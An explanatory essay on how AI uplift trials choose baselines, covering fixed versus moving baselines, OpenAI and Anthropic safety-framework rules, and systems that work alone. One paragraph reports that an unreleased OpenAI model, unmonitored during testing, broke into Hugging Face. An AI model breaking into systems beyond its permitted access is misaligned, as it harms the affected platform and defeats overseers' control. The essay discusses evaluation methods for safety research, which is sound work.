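OpenAI allows this argument in limited circumstances. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, determine that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

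A current baseline also describes how people work now. The internet has changed since 2021, as search engines now show AI-written answers and websites contain AI-written text. Researchers can block chatbots, but they can't easily restore the old web or people's old habits. For example, many of the developers in METR's trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that society has to deal with the total increase in what people can do, not just the latest addition. A fixed baseline also lets researchers compare results from different years. With a moving baseline, a smaller uplift could mean that the new model is weaker or that the reference group has better tools.

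Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards in absolute terms, and commits to acknowledging significant risks even when its own models add little to the risks from other companies. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

A baseline fixed at a past date has a disadvantage, because tools other than AI also improve. If one group had the laboratory equipment of 2021 and the other had today's equipment and a model, the difference in their results would include the benefit of the newer equipment. The biology trials avoid this by giving both groups the same present-day resources and letting only one use language models. This comparison measures the contribution of AI as a whole, provided that the reference group doesn't get AI help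 through a search engine.

Comparing progress with a historical trend can also hide AI's contribution. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if progress stayed at its usual pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The trend is a sensible reference for Anthropic's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway acceleration, but acceleration relative to a trend is a different quantity from uplift.

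Researchers can use more than one baseline. A trial could have three groups: one without language models, one with the models already available, and one with the new model as well. Comparing the third group with the first would show the total uplift, and comparing it with the second would show what releasing the new model adds. Detecting a small addition would still require a very large trial.

### When the system works alone

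An uplift trial is most useful when the person does an essential part of the work. If a system can complete the task by itself, as Claude did in Mercor's accounting study, the trial mostly measures whether people hand the task over to it, and the result may understate what the system can do.

Cybersecurity is the first field where novices with the tools of 2021 are no longer the relevant comparison. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

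The danger may also arise without a malicious user. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An uplift trial would not measure this risk, since it tests how much a model helps people with a task they have chosen.

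Researchers need to test what such systems can do without a skilled person. They could give a system a goal and the necessary tools in a closed environment, then record how often it succeeds, what each attempt costs and how often it needs help. They should also state who set up the tools and access, because a system that works alone after an expert has set it up still depends on that expert.

In biology, someone usually still has to do the physical work, so uplift trials remain useful there. These trials could add a group of people with no relevant training who only carry out the system's instructions. If they did as well as trained people using the same system, lack of skill would no longer be much of a barrier. OpenAI's highest biological threshold also includes the case where a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole process without human intervention.
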